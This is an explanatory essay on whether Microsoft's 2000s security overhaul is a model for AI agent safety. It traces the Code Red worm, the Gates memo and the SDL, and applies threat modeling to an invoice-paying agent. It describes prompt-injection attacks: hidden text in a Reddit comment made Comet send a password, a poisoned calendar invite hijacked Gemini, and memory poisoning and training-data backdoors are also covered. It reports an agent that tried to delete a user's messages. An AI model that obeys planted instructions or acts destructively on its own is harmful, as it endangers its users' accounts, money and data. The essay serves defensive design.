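# Whether Microsoft's security overhaul of the 2000s is a template for AI agent safety

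## Why a 2002 memo from Microsoft comes up in debates about AI agents

On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and chairman, emailed all employees to say that security would now come before new features. The memo launched Trustworthy Computing, an initiative to repair Microsoft's security record at a time when its Windows software ran most of the world's personal computers. Over the following years, Microsoft rebuilt its engineering process to put security first. People now cite the episode in debates about AI agents, systems in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools with little or no step-by-step approval. Writers on agent security see a familiar pattern in companies rushing a powerful, easily attacked product to market, and they ask whether Microsoft's approach could work for the AI industry too. The answer depends a good deal on how closely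 agents' problems resemble those of Windows in 2001.

### The worms of 2001

On 19 July 2001, a worm named Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, according to *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* by Moore and Shannon (2001), who tracked it from research networks in California. At its peak, it infected more than 2,000 new machines a minute. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Willemssen (2001) explained to a congressional subcommittee that a worm copies itself from one system to another without human involvement, whereas a virus needs somebody to open or run a file.

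Code Red attacked IIS, Microsoft's web server for Windows. Each infected server tried random internet addresses and sent any web server it found a request that made vulnerable machines run the worm too. On English-language machines, the worm then defaced the web pages. Its author also programmed it to flood the White House website with traffic, but aimed the flood at a numerical address that the White House could easily change, and set the worm to stop spreading at midnight. Moore and Shannon concluded that the worm did little damage and that luck was a big reason.

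The Code Red worm was still disruptive. In *Information Security*, testimony for the audit office of the US Congress, Rhodes (2001) cited reports that the Defense Department had briefly shut its public websites, a Treasury service had disconnected itself from the internet, and FedEx had delivered packages late. Rhodes also cited an estimate from the research firm Computer Economics that the attacks had cost more than $2.4 billion. The worm destroyed almost nothing, but that figure covers cleaning, inspecting and patching servers as well as lost working time. It should be treated with some caution because a single firm produced it within weeks of the attacks.

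Nimda followed on 18 September. According to CERT/CC (2001), an internet security center at Carnegie Mellon University, it spread as an email attachment that some versions of Microsoft's software ran as soon as the reader previewed the message. It also spread through web pages on infected servers, shared folders, and flaws in IIS, including back doors left by a relative of Code Red. CERT/CC advised owners of infected machines to wipe the disk and reinstall everything.

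Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, told enterprises hit by both worms to "immediately investigate alternatives to IIS" (Bekker, 2001, *Gartner: Consider Dumping IIS*). Its analyst John Pescatore acknowledged that rival web servers also had security breaches, but noted that patches for IIS came "almost weekly". He thought the attacks would continue until Microsoft released a completely rewritten server, which Gartner did not expect before the end of 2002.

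Security had little standing inside the company either. Christopher Budd joined the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handled reported flaws, in April 2001. In BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012), he recalled that the team belonged to the Windows Server marketing organization because no other part of Microsoft saw the value of fixing such flaws. The team kept a list of the reasons product groups gave for leaving a flaw alone, including "It's just a theoretical issue."

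### The memo of 15 January 2002

Gates's email soon leaked, and The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) contains the full text. When employees faced a choice between adding features and resolving security issues, Gates wrote, "we need to choose security." This central rule was to apply at every stage of development and to every kind of software Microsoft made.

Gates also set a standard for what he called Trustworthy Computing, which was to be "as available, reliable and secure as electricity, water services and telephony." He argued that people in rich countries do not wonder whether the water will run, and that they discuss confidential business by telephone without worrying about who is listening. Computing fell well short of that standard. The memo's three goals were availability, security and privacy, so its scope was wider than keeping attackers out. Gates also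 spent a good part of it arguing for .NET, the web services platform Microsoft was about to launch. He promised secure-coding training for all developers and intensive reviews of Windows and other products in the coming months. A formal process, the Security Development Lifecycle, came later. The memo set no numerical target or deadline for reaching the standard.

Gates gave largely commercial reasons. He wrote that without better security, customers would be unwilling or unable to use the rest of Microsoft's work, and that a flaw in one product damaged their view of the whole company. He also mentioned the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and that year's "highly publicized computer viruses" as reminders of what was at stake. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) names Code Red, Nimda and the "I Love You" virus of 2000 as the attacks that led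 to the memo.

The Register suspected the memo was "another PR smokescreen". In *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, Cherry (2002) counted it as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year. A Windows administrator quoted in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) said, "I've heard that before," recalling that Microsoft had promoted one version of Windows after another as the secure one.

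The memo also met with goodwill. Swoyer found many users readier than the analysts to believe Gates, partly because a similar memo in 1995 had turned the company toward the internet. Cherry thought this initiative more likely to succeed than earlier ones because it came from the top. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, congratulated Gates in an interview for Fisher's *Gates: Security Over Features* (2002). A few days later, *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), on Schneier's own website, Schneier on Security, was more guarded. It argued that trust has to be earned and that progress toward trustworthiness is harder to judge than progress through a list of features. Budd, one insider whose job the memo made easier, later accepted that it had blunted criticism but remembered it mainly as the moment when product groups stopped resisting the response team.

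### What was wrong with the web server

Code Red exploited a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner did not permit. The flaw was in idq.dll, a file in a search feature for IIS. Programs store incoming data in a reserved section of memory called a buffer, and the code in idq.dll did not check whether the web address in a visitor's request would fit. If the address was too long, the excess overflowed into neighboring memory. Random excess crashed the web server, but an attacker could choose the excess so that the server ran it as a program.

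An *exploit* is the means an attacker uses to take advantage of a vulnerability. CERT/CC's *"Code Red" Worm Exploiting Buffer Overflow In IIS Indexing Service DLL* (2001) shows Code Red's exploit, a request for a file named default.ida followed by a long run of the letter N to fill the buffer and a short string of encoded instructions.

Microsoft had warned its customers a month before, on 18 June, when it published a security bulletin about the flaw in idq.dll (Microsoft, 2001). A *security bulletin* is a vendor's public notice of one or more vulnerabilities, with the update that fixes them. Microsoft credited an outside firm, eEye Digital Security, with reporting the flaw, explained who was at risk, and urged administrators to install the patch at once. The patch added the missing check on input, but hundreds of thousands of servers were still running without it on 19 July. A bulletin protects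 only the customers who act on it, and Gates wrote in the memo that fixes ought to reach people automatically.

The *attack surface* of a system is all the points at which an outsider can send input to it or act on it. Idq.dll enlarged the attack surface of machines whose owners had no use for it. Windows 2000 Server installed IIS by default, and every installation of IIS included idq.dll, which accepted requests whenever IIS was running, even with the search feature switched off. An administrator could disconnect the file from the web server, but adding or removing another Windows component could reconnect it.

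*Least privilege* is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. Idq.dll had far more permissions than it needed to handle search queries. It ran with the full rights of the operating system, so an attacker who took it over could reformat the disk or add new administrators. Microsoft's programmers had written a check on the credentials of anyone who asked for an administrative file, but the overflow happened before the program reached that check. The same programming mistake in a component with few rights would have been a much smaller problem.

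### Agents and prompt injection

The security engineer Eric Rescorla gives a simple example of an AI agent in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026). A user asks for a meeting with Alice and Bob. The model replies with specially structured text that names a calendar tool. A surrounding program picks up that text, runs the tool, and returns the times when both people are free. The model then calls a second tool to create the invitation and tells the user that the meeting is in the calendar. The user need not see the steps between the request and the result. Some tools are as narrow as this calendar, while others let the model run any command on the user's computer. To add a tool, a developer mostly has to describe what it does.

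*Prompt injection* is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent follows them. Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* describes a test on Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity. Researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment by writing them in white text on a white background, which a person would not see but the model would still receive. They then asked Comet to summarize the page. The agent followed the hidden instructions, generated a temporary password for the test user's Perplexity account, and sent it to the supposed attacker.

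Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) calls this the indirect form of the attack and also recognizes a direct form, in which the attacker types the malicious instructions into the system. Both forms work because a language model takes in everything, from its operator's commands to a stranger's web page, as one stream of input. Traditional computing systems try to keep program code and user data apart, but the overflow in idq.dll let data run as code.

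Some of the older vocabulary fits agents easily. An email agent's attack surface includes every message anyone sends its owner. Least privilege means limiting which tools the model can call. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre tells designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. "Vulnerability" is harder to apply. Microsoft repaired idq.dll by adding a check its programmers had left out, but people disagree about what the equivalent repair to Comet would be.

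### Security and safety

Security is the ability to resist an attacker. Safety is broader and means not causing harm, whether or not there is an attacker. Rescorla uses "safety" more narrowly, for cases in which nobody involved is malicious, and says that this convention is common but not universal. In one such case, an agent tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on AI safety and alignment, although no one had planted an instruction. Other cases are harder to classify, such as when a user whose harmless request is refused rephrases it until the model complies. The user may have bypassed a limit that the designers intended without meaning to attack anything.

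The relevance of the comparison with Microsoft depends largely on whether attackers cause the harm that agents do. Idq.dll handled ordinary requests for years and became dangerous when somebody sent a hostile one. Gates included availability among the memo's goals, which covers crashes that no attacker causes, but he asked employees to choose between features and security. Microsoft's experience therefore applies directly if the harm from agents comes mainly from attackers, but it covers less of the problem if a large share comes from agents that go wrong by themselves.

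Rescorla divides safety from security less sharply, tracing both kinds of failure in AI models to the same unpredictability. Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, and although they make mistakes, the software is largely predictable in normal use. Developers train an AI model instead, and because the training is imperfect, the model may respond badly to an input very close to those it learned from, or respond differently to the same input on two occasions. Attackers search for such inputs, but ordinary users can also come across them by accident. Rescorla describes the best current practice for both safety and security as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do.

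### Three answers to the question of transfer

At the Black Hat security conference, researchers presented an attack that used a poisoned calendar invitation to take control of an assistant running on Google's Gemini model. The attack prompted two writers to bring up Microsoft's history, from which they drew different lessons. Unmitigated Risk's *Talent Isn't a Security Strategy*, by a former Microsoft engineer, argues that developers would catch such attacks before release if they did what Microsoft's teams learned to do, which is to treat all input as hostile and map every point where it enters a trusted part of the system. Second Thoughts argues that the architecture has to change first, because agents, like Windows 95, are insecure by design and patches can't fix that. A third view is that Microsoft's methods wouldn't address most agent failures because they differ too much from software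 flaws. They arise from training rather than from a line of code that someone can correct, and they can happen without an attacker.

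## How Microsoft reorganized its engineering, 2002 to 2008

About two weeks after Gates's memo, Microsoft stopped work on new features for Windows. Starting on 1 February 2002, some 8,500 engineers spent roughly two months reviewing and testing its code for security flaws. Microsoft calls such a pause a *security push*. Over the next two years, the company turned this emergency effort into a permanent process, the *Security Development Lifecycle* (SDL), which adds security tasks and checkpoints to each phase of development. The SDL has been mandatory since 2004, according to Microsoft (2012).

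### The Windows security push

Microsoft already had a team that worked on secure code. *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (Howard, 2000) described it as a central consulting group that served many products through training, tools and testing. In recollections Microsoft published for the memo's twentieth anniversary, Michael Howard said that working closely with individual development teams had gone well but "simply wasn't scalable." The same questions about code kept coming up, so Howard and his colleague David LeBlanc answered them in a book, *Writing Secure Code*. Howard gave Gates a copy in December 2001, at the end of a two-hour meeting about vulnerabilities.

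The idea of pausing Windows development to work on security came from .NET, the platform Gates promoted in the memo. In late 2001 the .NET developers decided to work only on security until they were comfortable shipping the product. In Stevenson's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, estimated that between one and two thousand people were involved. In SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Shares Untold Story Behind Security Development Lifecycle*, his colleague Glenn Pittaway remembered only a few hundred developers. Pittaway called Windows, which was far bigger, a "9,000-person supertanker" and said that stopping it had at first seemed ridiculous.

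Lipner's team drew up a plan in December, before Gates sent the memo, and senior managers approved it. In January the team wrote training materials and built a database to make sure a specific developer signed off on each file in Windows. In the last week of the month, about four people trained all 8,500 contributors to Windows, repeatedly filling a room that held 950. Developers, testers and program managers took separate courses.

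The engineers began with *threat models*, which are structured lists of what a system must protect, how someone could attack it and what counters each attack. They used the models to rank code by how exposed it was and how badly it could go wrong. Then they reviewed the code, attacked their own product, and looked for features that could run with fewer rights or not run at all. Sample programs for outside developers got top priority, even though they don't run as part of Windows, because Lipner expected customers to copy them into their own applications with as few changes as possible. By the end of March the teams had settled on design changes and started to fix vulnerabilities. Much of the repair and testing came later, in the normal development cycle.

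After the push, Microsoft also built its next server system with a compiler option called /GS. This was an early *exploit mitigation*, a feature that leaves a vulnerability in place but makes it harder for attackers to use. Lipner explained that a programmer could still write an overflow like the one in idq.dll, but an attacker who triggered it was now much more likely to cause an error than to run hostile code.

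Lipner later described the two-month push as chaotic in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. He said that his team had stayed only one step ahead of the developers and that its threat modeling practices were "immature and pretty awful."

In *Trustworthy Computing*, a July email to customers, Gates (2002) wrote that Microsoft had expected the stoppage to last 30 days. It took nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million. Other accounts give a longer duration, such as the 10 to 12 weeks reported in Thurrott's *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (2002). The cost figure is Microsoft's own estimate, given without a breakdown. It works out at about $12,000 per engineer, which suggests that it mainly covers paid time and leaves out what Microsoft lost by shipping later. At the launch of Windows Server 2003 the following April, chief executive Steve Ballmer spoke of a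 $200 million investment in Trustworthy Computing, according to MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003).

Other product groups followed between March and July 2002, including those for Office, the SQL Server database and the Exchange email system. Lipner said each also stopped development for one to two months.

Lipner and Howard, two of the pushes' organizers, acknowledged in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005) that Microsoft had compressed into a short period work that belonged in several phases of development. The new server system was nearly complete when its push began, so the engineers were writing threat models for a design they had already built. Lipner told Stevenson that for the next version of Windows they would do threat modeling earlier, when it would have the most effect. Howard's *How Do They Do It?*, a guide for outside developers, adds that code reviews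 suffer when a team crowds too many into a short time, and that a push alone cannot build security into a product.

### Secure by default

Microsoft organized its security work under four principles, which it abbreviates as SD3+C. *Secure by design* means planning and writing software so that it resists attack. *Secure by default* means assuming that some flaws will remain and limiting their harm by shipping the product with little-used features turned off and the rest running with only the rights they need. *Secure in deployment* means giving customers guidance, tools and easy updates. *Communications* means preparing for reports of vulnerabilities and telling customers openly how to protect themselves.

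Idq.dll had violated the secure-by-default principle on both counts. In Windows Server 2003, Microsoft turned off or reduced more than 30 settings, and IIS stayed off until an administrator chose to install it. Scott Charney, the company's chief security strategist, described these changes in an interview that Microsoft (2003) published on the memo's first anniversary. Customers were used to products with everything switched on, and one chief information officer asked Charney for a tool to turn it all back on automatically. Microsoft preferred to make customers choose which services they wanted.

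Microsoft's own staff ran into the new defaults as well. Lipner told Stevenson that he got an "Access Denied" message when he tried to copy files to a shared folder on a test version of Windows XP's first service pack, a large free update. By default, new shared folders now let other people read files but not add any. Microsoft also moved many services from accounts with full system rights to accounts with fewer rights, so an attacker who broke into one could do much less.

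Microsoft later advised its teams to turn a feature off by default if fewer than 80 percent of a program's users used it. It acknowledged that teams often find this percentage hard to measure because a product serves many kinds of users.

Deploying patches mattered because Code Red had infected servers for which a patch already existed. When Microsoft's executives asked customers what to fix first, they consistently said patching. Different groups within the company had built their own update installers, some of them incompatible. Customers also wanted patches immediately and wanted them thoroughly tested. Microsoft chose thorough testing, which slowed releases somewhat. It also released Software Update Services, which let a business test patches on its own systems and then distribute the approved ones automatically. In 2003 the company moved to a regular release day for security updates,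 known as Patch Tuesday.

### The lifecycle phase by phase

Lipner recalled in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* that senior leaders authorized the SDL after a briefing and that it launched in July 2004. Lipner and Howard describe it as a set of additions to the way Microsoft already built software. Development phases overlapped in practice because teams often returned to requirements and design while writing code.

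In the *requirements* phase, a product team asked the central security team for an advisor, known at Microsoft as a "security buddy." The advisor reviewed the team's plans and explained which security milestones and release conditions would apply, given the product's size, complexity and risk. The advisor stayed with the product until release and warned its managers if the security work fell behind. The product team set security objectives and worked out how its software would fit with other programs customers were likely to run alongside it.

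During the design phase, the people responsible for each component built a threat model. They listed the assets the component managed and the interfaces through which someone could reach those assets. They identified the threats to each asset, estimated how likely each threat was to do harm, and chose countermeasures. For idq.dll, they would have listed control of the server as an asset, web requests from strangers as an interface, and an overlong address as one threat. The countermeasures would have included a length check and reduced rights. The team also used the model to identify the code that needed the most careful review and testing later.

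Designers documented the attack surface in the same phase, so that they could notice and question every addition to it. They also identified the components that the whole product's security depended on. Some teams could set extra conditions for release. A team whose product was frequently attacked, for example, might require a period in which outsiders reported no vulnerabilities that were still in the new version.

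During *implementation*, developers wrote code under rules meant to prevent common mistakes. Howard's guide lists functions that Microsoft banned from new code, including strcpy, an old C function that copies text without checking whether it fits the space available. Developers also ran *static analysis* tools, which scan source code for dangerous patterns without running the program. Microsoft had built two, PREfix and PREfast, and required developers to fix the security issues that PREfast flagged. The tools were good at finding buffer overflows but missed other errors, so trained developers still had to read the code.

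Testers added *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program malformed input to see whether it fails. In the simplest version Howard describes, a tester collects valid files, corrupts them systematically, and opens each one in the program. The tester might swap random bytes, or find a number in the file and make it far too large. Fuzzing could catch errors that static analysis missed, but engineers had to build or configure a fuzzing tool for every file format and network protocol. It also wasn't guaranteed to find every bug, since a team could run it only for a limited time.

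Microsoft kept the security push in the *verification* phase, when the software had all its features and outside users were testing it. Lipner and Howard admit that the first pushes came at this stage by "historical accident," because the products had already reached it. But they came to think the timing made sense because reviewers could examine the finished version, including old code that hadn't changed for the new release. The team assigned a name and a priority to every file, and the push could not end until someone had reviewed all the top-priority code, so its length depended mostly on how much code there was.

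During *release*, the central security team carried out the Final Security Review before the product could ship. *Servicing* followed, because Lipner and Howard did not expect any process to produce software free of vulnerabilities.

*Behind The Scenes*, by Hensing, an engineer on the central team, describes how Microsoft handled reported flaws. A duty officer at the Security Response Center opened an investigation, and a technical specialist reproduced the problem and searched the surrounding code for similar ones. The specialist sometimes found a route to the vulnerable code that the product team had not known about. The product team wrote the fix, and the specialist tested it. Other engineers looked for workarounds that customers could use in the meantime. When attackers were exploiting a flaw in how Windows handled one image format, Microsoft published a workaround within 24 hours of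 the first report.

Dedicated staff also wrote a post-mortem on security defects. According to Howard's guide, it covered whether the mistake was in the design or the code, whether it affected other versions and, if not, why, which tests or tools could have found it, and whether Microsoft needed to change its training, tools or process. For a coding mistake, the post-mortem included the lines that the fix had changed. Microsoft used the answers to revise the SDL twice a year, so one team's mistake could lead to a new rule for all teams.

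### Advisors, training and the mandate

The Secure Windows Initiative became Microsoft's central security team. It maintained the SDL, supplied advisors to product teams, developed the training, investigated vulnerabilities and carried out the Final Security Reviews. Microsoft deliberately kept it small relative to the number of engineers. Its advisors helped product teams solve security problems, but the product teams remained responsible for security and did most of the work. Lipner and Howard considered such a group critical to the SDL's success and preferred to have it inside the company because its members needed frequent contact with developers and access to sensitive information.

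Microsoft required all engineers whose products came under the SDL to take security training every year. Lipner and Howard explain that new graduates generally lacked the necessary skills, and that even those who had taken security courses were more likely to have studied encryption than buffer overflows. Howard's guide distinguishes security features, such as a firewall, from secure features, which are ordinary functions built to withstand attack. Universities mostly taught security features. Engineers needed to retrain every year because attacks changed, and a kind of bug that had seemed minor could become a serious vulnerability.

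Microsoft also devised metrics, which senior product managers and company executives were to receive regularly. Lipner and Howard concede that software security is very difficult to measure reliably, so the company relied on proxies. These ranged from the share of engineers with up-to-date training to the rate at which people discovered vulnerabilities after release. The figures would show whether a team was improving and how it compared with others, although a team can complete all its training and still write insecure code. Microsoft was still introducing the metrics in 2005.

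The mandate covered software that Microsoft expected customers to use in an organization (such as a company, university, government or nonprofit), connect to a network, or trust with personal or sensitive information. Very little software was exempt. Lipner and Howard give the example of a stand-alone game for very young children, and even that game was not allowed to interfere with the security of the system it ran on. Later guidance narrowed this exemption by covering any product aimed at children aged 13 or younger.

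Microsoft's security requirements changed every six months. So that teams could still plan, the later guidance generally required a product to meet the requirements in force on the day its team registered it for review. The product also had to meet every requirement that was more than a year old at release, so a slow project couldn't rely on old rules indefinitely. The security team could add a requirement at any time if a new threat or an important new tool appeared.

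Mark Cartwright, a security manager, said in Microsoft's anniversary recollections that some product groups had complained that the SDL was too centered on Windows. In response, the company kept one process but let the requirements vary by type of product. Lipner said the aim had been to avoid "needless mandates and needless uniformity."

The first products to go through the complete SDL came out in November 2005, according to Microsoft (2005). They were SQL Server 2005, the programming package Visual Studio 2005 and a test version of the business software BizTalk Server 2006. Windows Server 2003, the product Microsoft most often cited as proof that the SDL worked, had gone through only part of it. Microsoft later published the process for other developers to use, though its accounts differ on whether this was in 2007 or 2008.

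### The Final Security Review

In the *Final Security Review*, a security team independent of a product's developers checks the product before release. Microsoft introduced the review in late 2002 and early 2003 for Windows Server 2003, where it significantly affected the default settings. Lipner and Howard say that reviewers had to answer a single question: whether the software was secure enough to deliver to customers.

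The review took place two to six months before the software was complete, depending on the size of the product. By then the code had to be stable, with few changes left except security fixes, because later changes could introduce flaws the reviewers had never seen. Microsoft's *Phase 5*, guidance from 2012, gives a shorter lead time of four to six weeks before release and says the review could last from a few days to six weeks.

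The product team first filled in a questionnaire, and a member of the security team interviewed them about it. Howard's sample questions include which protocols the team has fuzzed, whether the product listens for connections from people who have not identified themselves, and whether any of the code runs with full system rights, as idq.dll did, and if so, why.

Reviewers next went through bugs that the team had decided not to fix or had reclassified as unrelated to security, to check for the kind of excuse that the Security Response Center had collected in 2001. They also looked at vulnerabilities in earlier versions and in competitors' products, and asked how the team had dealt with each type. For a major release, specialists did *penetration testing*, attacking the product as an outsider would, and Microsoft could bring in contractors to help. Hensing reports that the testers sometimes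 had to build and demonstrate a working attack before a product team would accept that a flaw was serious.

Lipner and Howard stress that the review was meant to give the product team and top management an overall picture of how well the software would stand up to attack, not just a pass or fail result. They did not expect it to find every remaining vulnerability. If the reviewers found a pattern of vulnerabilities, the team had to fix them, then go back to the phase that should have caught them and deal with the cause, for instance by improving its training or tools.

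A late review only samples the code. If testers find many flaws in a few weeks, there are probably many more that they did not reach, and fixing the ones they found leaves the others in place. Lipner and Howard applied this reasoning to penetration testing, and took a large number of flaws found at this stage as evidence that the earlier work had failed.

Under the 2012 guidance, a product could pass the review outright or pass with exceptions, which the team had to record and correct in the next release. The advisor could grant an exception if the overall risk was tolerable. If the advisor and the team could not agree, the product could not ship until the team met the outstanding requirements or successfully appealed to higher management. In an appeal, the two sides wrote a joint report on the risk and the business reasons for accepting it, which usually went to the executives responsible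 for the product and for security and privacy. A team that falsely claimed to have passed failed immediately, and its case went straight to executives.

An advisor could stop a release, but executives could overrule the advisor. The reviewers were independent of the developers but not of Microsoft, and the procedure did not require the company to tell outsiders about exceptions. The protection the review gave depended on what executives did when a deadline was at stake.

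### What the work cost in delay

The server system was the first product to be delayed. In April 2002, *Microsoft Pushes Back XP Upgrade Roll Out* (Galli, 2002) reported that Trustworthy Computing had caused the delay and that customers would have to wait until early 2003. Microsoft launched the system as Windows Server 2003 on 24 April 2003.

Windows XP Service Pack 2 caused more disruption. The early pushes had mainly improved unreleased products, so most customers would have had to buy an upgrade to benefit. The service pack improved security for existing Windows XP owners for free. Its manager, Todd Wanke, told Thurrott in *Programming Windows* that the original idea in mid-2003, after new worms had struck, was to switch on the built-in firewall and ship. Wanke expected this to take three months, but it took more than a year as the plan grew to include changes to memory protection, email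 and web browsing. Microsoft released the service pack on 6 August 2004, according to *Microsoft Slowly Delivering on Security Promises* (Cherry, 2004).

Microsoft moved developers from other projects to finish the service pack, which delayed those projects too. MCPmag's *Springboard Upends the Microsoft Roadmap* (2004) reported that the first service pack for Windows Server 2003 would be more than a year late. The security work also pushed Windows Update Services, a patch distribution tool that would have helped protect other products, into 2005.

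The most prominent product delayed was Longhorn, the next version of Windows, later named Vista. In the spring of 2004, a Microsoft manager told IT World Canada that the company had moved developers from Longhorn to the service pack, so Longhorn's first test version would appear in early 2005 instead of mid-2004. The manager did not expect much long-term effect. A company spokesperson quoted in InternetNews' *Microsoft Keeps Longhorn Release Schedule Obscure* (2004) gave the earlier target as late 2004, which would make the delay only a few months. But MCPmag reported that by September, Microsoft had moved Longhorn's release from 2005 to 2006 and attributed the delay to the service pack.

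Security does not explain all of Vista's delay. Jim Allchin, the executive in charge of Windows, first pushed Longhorn back to 2004 partly to allow more time for new features. Another installment of *Programming Windows* recounts that Microsoft later scrapped its work on Longhorn and started over, while publicly citing the service pack as a distraction. The company had an interest in blaming security because it was a more respectable excuse than a failed design.

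The last delay came in March 2006, when Microsoft (2006) announced that businesses would get Vista in November but most consumers would have to wait until January 2007. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft To Delay Consumer Release of Vista to 2007* (2006) reported that Allchin said the software would be finished several weeks late, largely because of security work. eWeek reported that he also mentioned drivers and performance. The delay left some computer makers and retailers unable to prepare for the holidays, so Microsoft gave up the year's biggest sales season for its most important product.

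Microsoft originally planned to ship Longhorn in 2003, according to ITPro Today's *WinInfo Daily Update March 22 2006* (2006), so most consumers waited more than three years longer than planned. The delays that Microsoft attributed to security, first from 2005 to 2006 and then by several more weeks, account for a little over one of those years.

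## The case that the development process carries over to agents

People who think Microsoft's process would work for agents point out that an agent is a software product. A team decides which tools the agent can call, whose messages it reads and when it is ready for customers. They think most failures begin with those decisions, so they would require teams to follow a process like the SDL, with an independent review before release.

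Microsoft still holds this view. Its *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026), which presents two free tools for agent developers, reports that the costliest safety failures the company sees "almost always trace back to design mistakes that nobody questioned early enough." For example, a product team might give an agent access to a tool without working out what could go wrong. The developers have then built most of the system by the time a *red team* (a group that attacks a product to find its weaknesses) reports the problem. Microsoft gives no figures, so the claim is best read as the judgment of people who have seen many such products.

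The development process could also help prevent some failures that involve no faulty code. An agent can be "working as designed," as Microsoft puts it, and still do things that a person would probably not approve, because its permissions are too broad or its limits are unclear. A reviewer who reads the list of permissions before release might notice such problems.

### Microsoft's extension of the SDL to AI

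Microsoft still requires the SDL for its own products. Microsoft says the process now combines automated controls with human reviews, and it advises other companies to save human reviews for their most critical systems. In February 2026 Yonatan Zunger, Microsoft's deputy chief information security officer, announced an extension called SDL for AI and explained why the original process struggles with AI systems.

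Microsoft says that AI systems break down the boundaries between trusted code and outside input that the old process relied on. Hostile material can arrive through a prompt, a plugin, a retrieved file, a model update or the system's own memory. The output is also hard to predict, so a tester can't simply check it against a single correct answer.

Even a thorough code review can also miss flaws introduced through training data. For example, an attacker could tamper with the data used to train an identity-checking model so that it accepts anyone who shows it a particular picture. In addition, new models and tools arrive faster than reviewers can examine them with traditional methods.

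Zunger concluded that SDL for AI should be a way of working instead of a checklist, with guidance that engineers adapt to their own products and that feels like "partnership (not policing)." This is slightly at odds with what gave the original SDL its force. An advisor could delay a Microsoft product for failing to meet a written requirement, whereas a team can more easily argue its way around flexible guidance. Microsoft still wants some fixed rules, however. In later advice on monitoring AI systems, it recommends writing the standards into the development process as requirements, so that individual teams cannot opt out.

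The extension covers six areas:

- threat modeling for AI
- observability, which means keeping records good enough to show what a system did and why
- protection of an AI system's memory
- the identity and permissions of agents
- the publishing of models
- mechanisms for shutting a system down safely

Zunger promised practical guidance on each of them in the coming months, and by August Microsoft had published material on at least five. Threat modeling came first, by the end of February, followed by observability in March, agent permissions and identity by mid-May, and memory in June. In August Microsoft (2026) announced guidance for organizations that run agents on containing those that act without a user's explicit approval. Among other measures, it includes rapid shutdown mechanisms, according to Petri's *Microsoft Introduces AI Containment Strategies for Secure Enterprise Adoption*.

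### An agent that pays invoices

The process is easier to judge when applied to a particular product. Suppose a company wants an agent to read its accounts department's mail and pay the invoices it finds.

The team begins with a threat model. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends identifying what needs protection before thinking about attacks. Here that includes money in the bank, confidential mail, the list of suppliers' account numbers, and the staff's ability to rely on what the agent tells them. The most obvious attacker is a fraudster who sends an invoice with hidden text saying that a supplier has changed banks. Microsoft also asks teams to consider accidents, so the threat model should cover an agent that pays the same bill twice or misreads an amount.

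Next the team ranks the threats. Microsoft prefers to rank them by impact alone, so a large payment to a fraudster would rank above a late payment, however unlikely the fraud seemed. Risk managers often multiply impact by likelihood, but Microsoft thinks this gives false comfort with widely used AI systems, in which something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. It uses likelihood to choose the response, because people can deal with rare failures case by case but frequent ones need automatic controls. The team also writes down what the agent must never do, which could include paying into an account that no employee has verified.

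*AGENTWARD* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's operation into five stages, which the team could use to list the attack surface.

| Stage | What it involves for the invoice agent | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | Loading settings, plugins and other components | A tampered plugin for reading PDF files alters account numbers |
| Input | Reading emails, attachments, web pages and replies from tools | Hidden text in an invoice announces new bank details |
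| Memory | Keeping notes about suppliers between tasks | A false note saved in March redirects a payment in May |
| Decision | Choosing a tool, a payee and an amount | The agent mistakes a reminder for a second invoice |
| Execution | Making payments and sending mail | The agent pays a fraudster or forwards confidential mail |

Memory is the least familiar of these to anyone trained on ordinary software. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack based on cases that outside researchers reported. A user opens a shared document containing hidden instructions, and the assistant reads it with no visible effect. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant changes its memory so that the attacker receives every update to the user's schedule. A tester who checked only the assistant's first response to the document would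 have missed the attack.

The team next sets the agent's permissions. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* recommends starting with none and granting each one deliberately. The invoice agent needs to read one mailbox, look up purchase orders and submit payments, but not to open other mailboxes or edit suppliers' bank details. The payment service should pay only accounts on a list that employees maintain, and hold any payment above a set amount until a person approves it.

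Microsoft insists that ordinary code, not the model, should trigger this approval, because a hidden instruction could make the model skip it. The agent should also have its own identity instead of using an accountant's. The records would then show whether the agent or the accountant made a payment, and an administrator could cut off the agent without locking out the accountant.

Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body that the leading labs belong to, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. It discusses a proposal to deny an agent at least one of these. The invoice agent seems to need all three, so its developers can only narrow them. For a similar email agent, the Forum suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders, restricting access to the inbox,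 or sending mail only to approved recipients. But an invoice agent that read mail only from known suppliers would miss a new supplier's first invoice, and a fraudster who had broken into a known supplier's account could still reach it.

Human approval also has limits. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some users ignore confirmation requests or click through them, which can create an illusion of oversight. The company would therefore have to set the payment threshold high enough that its accountants received few requests and had time to read them.

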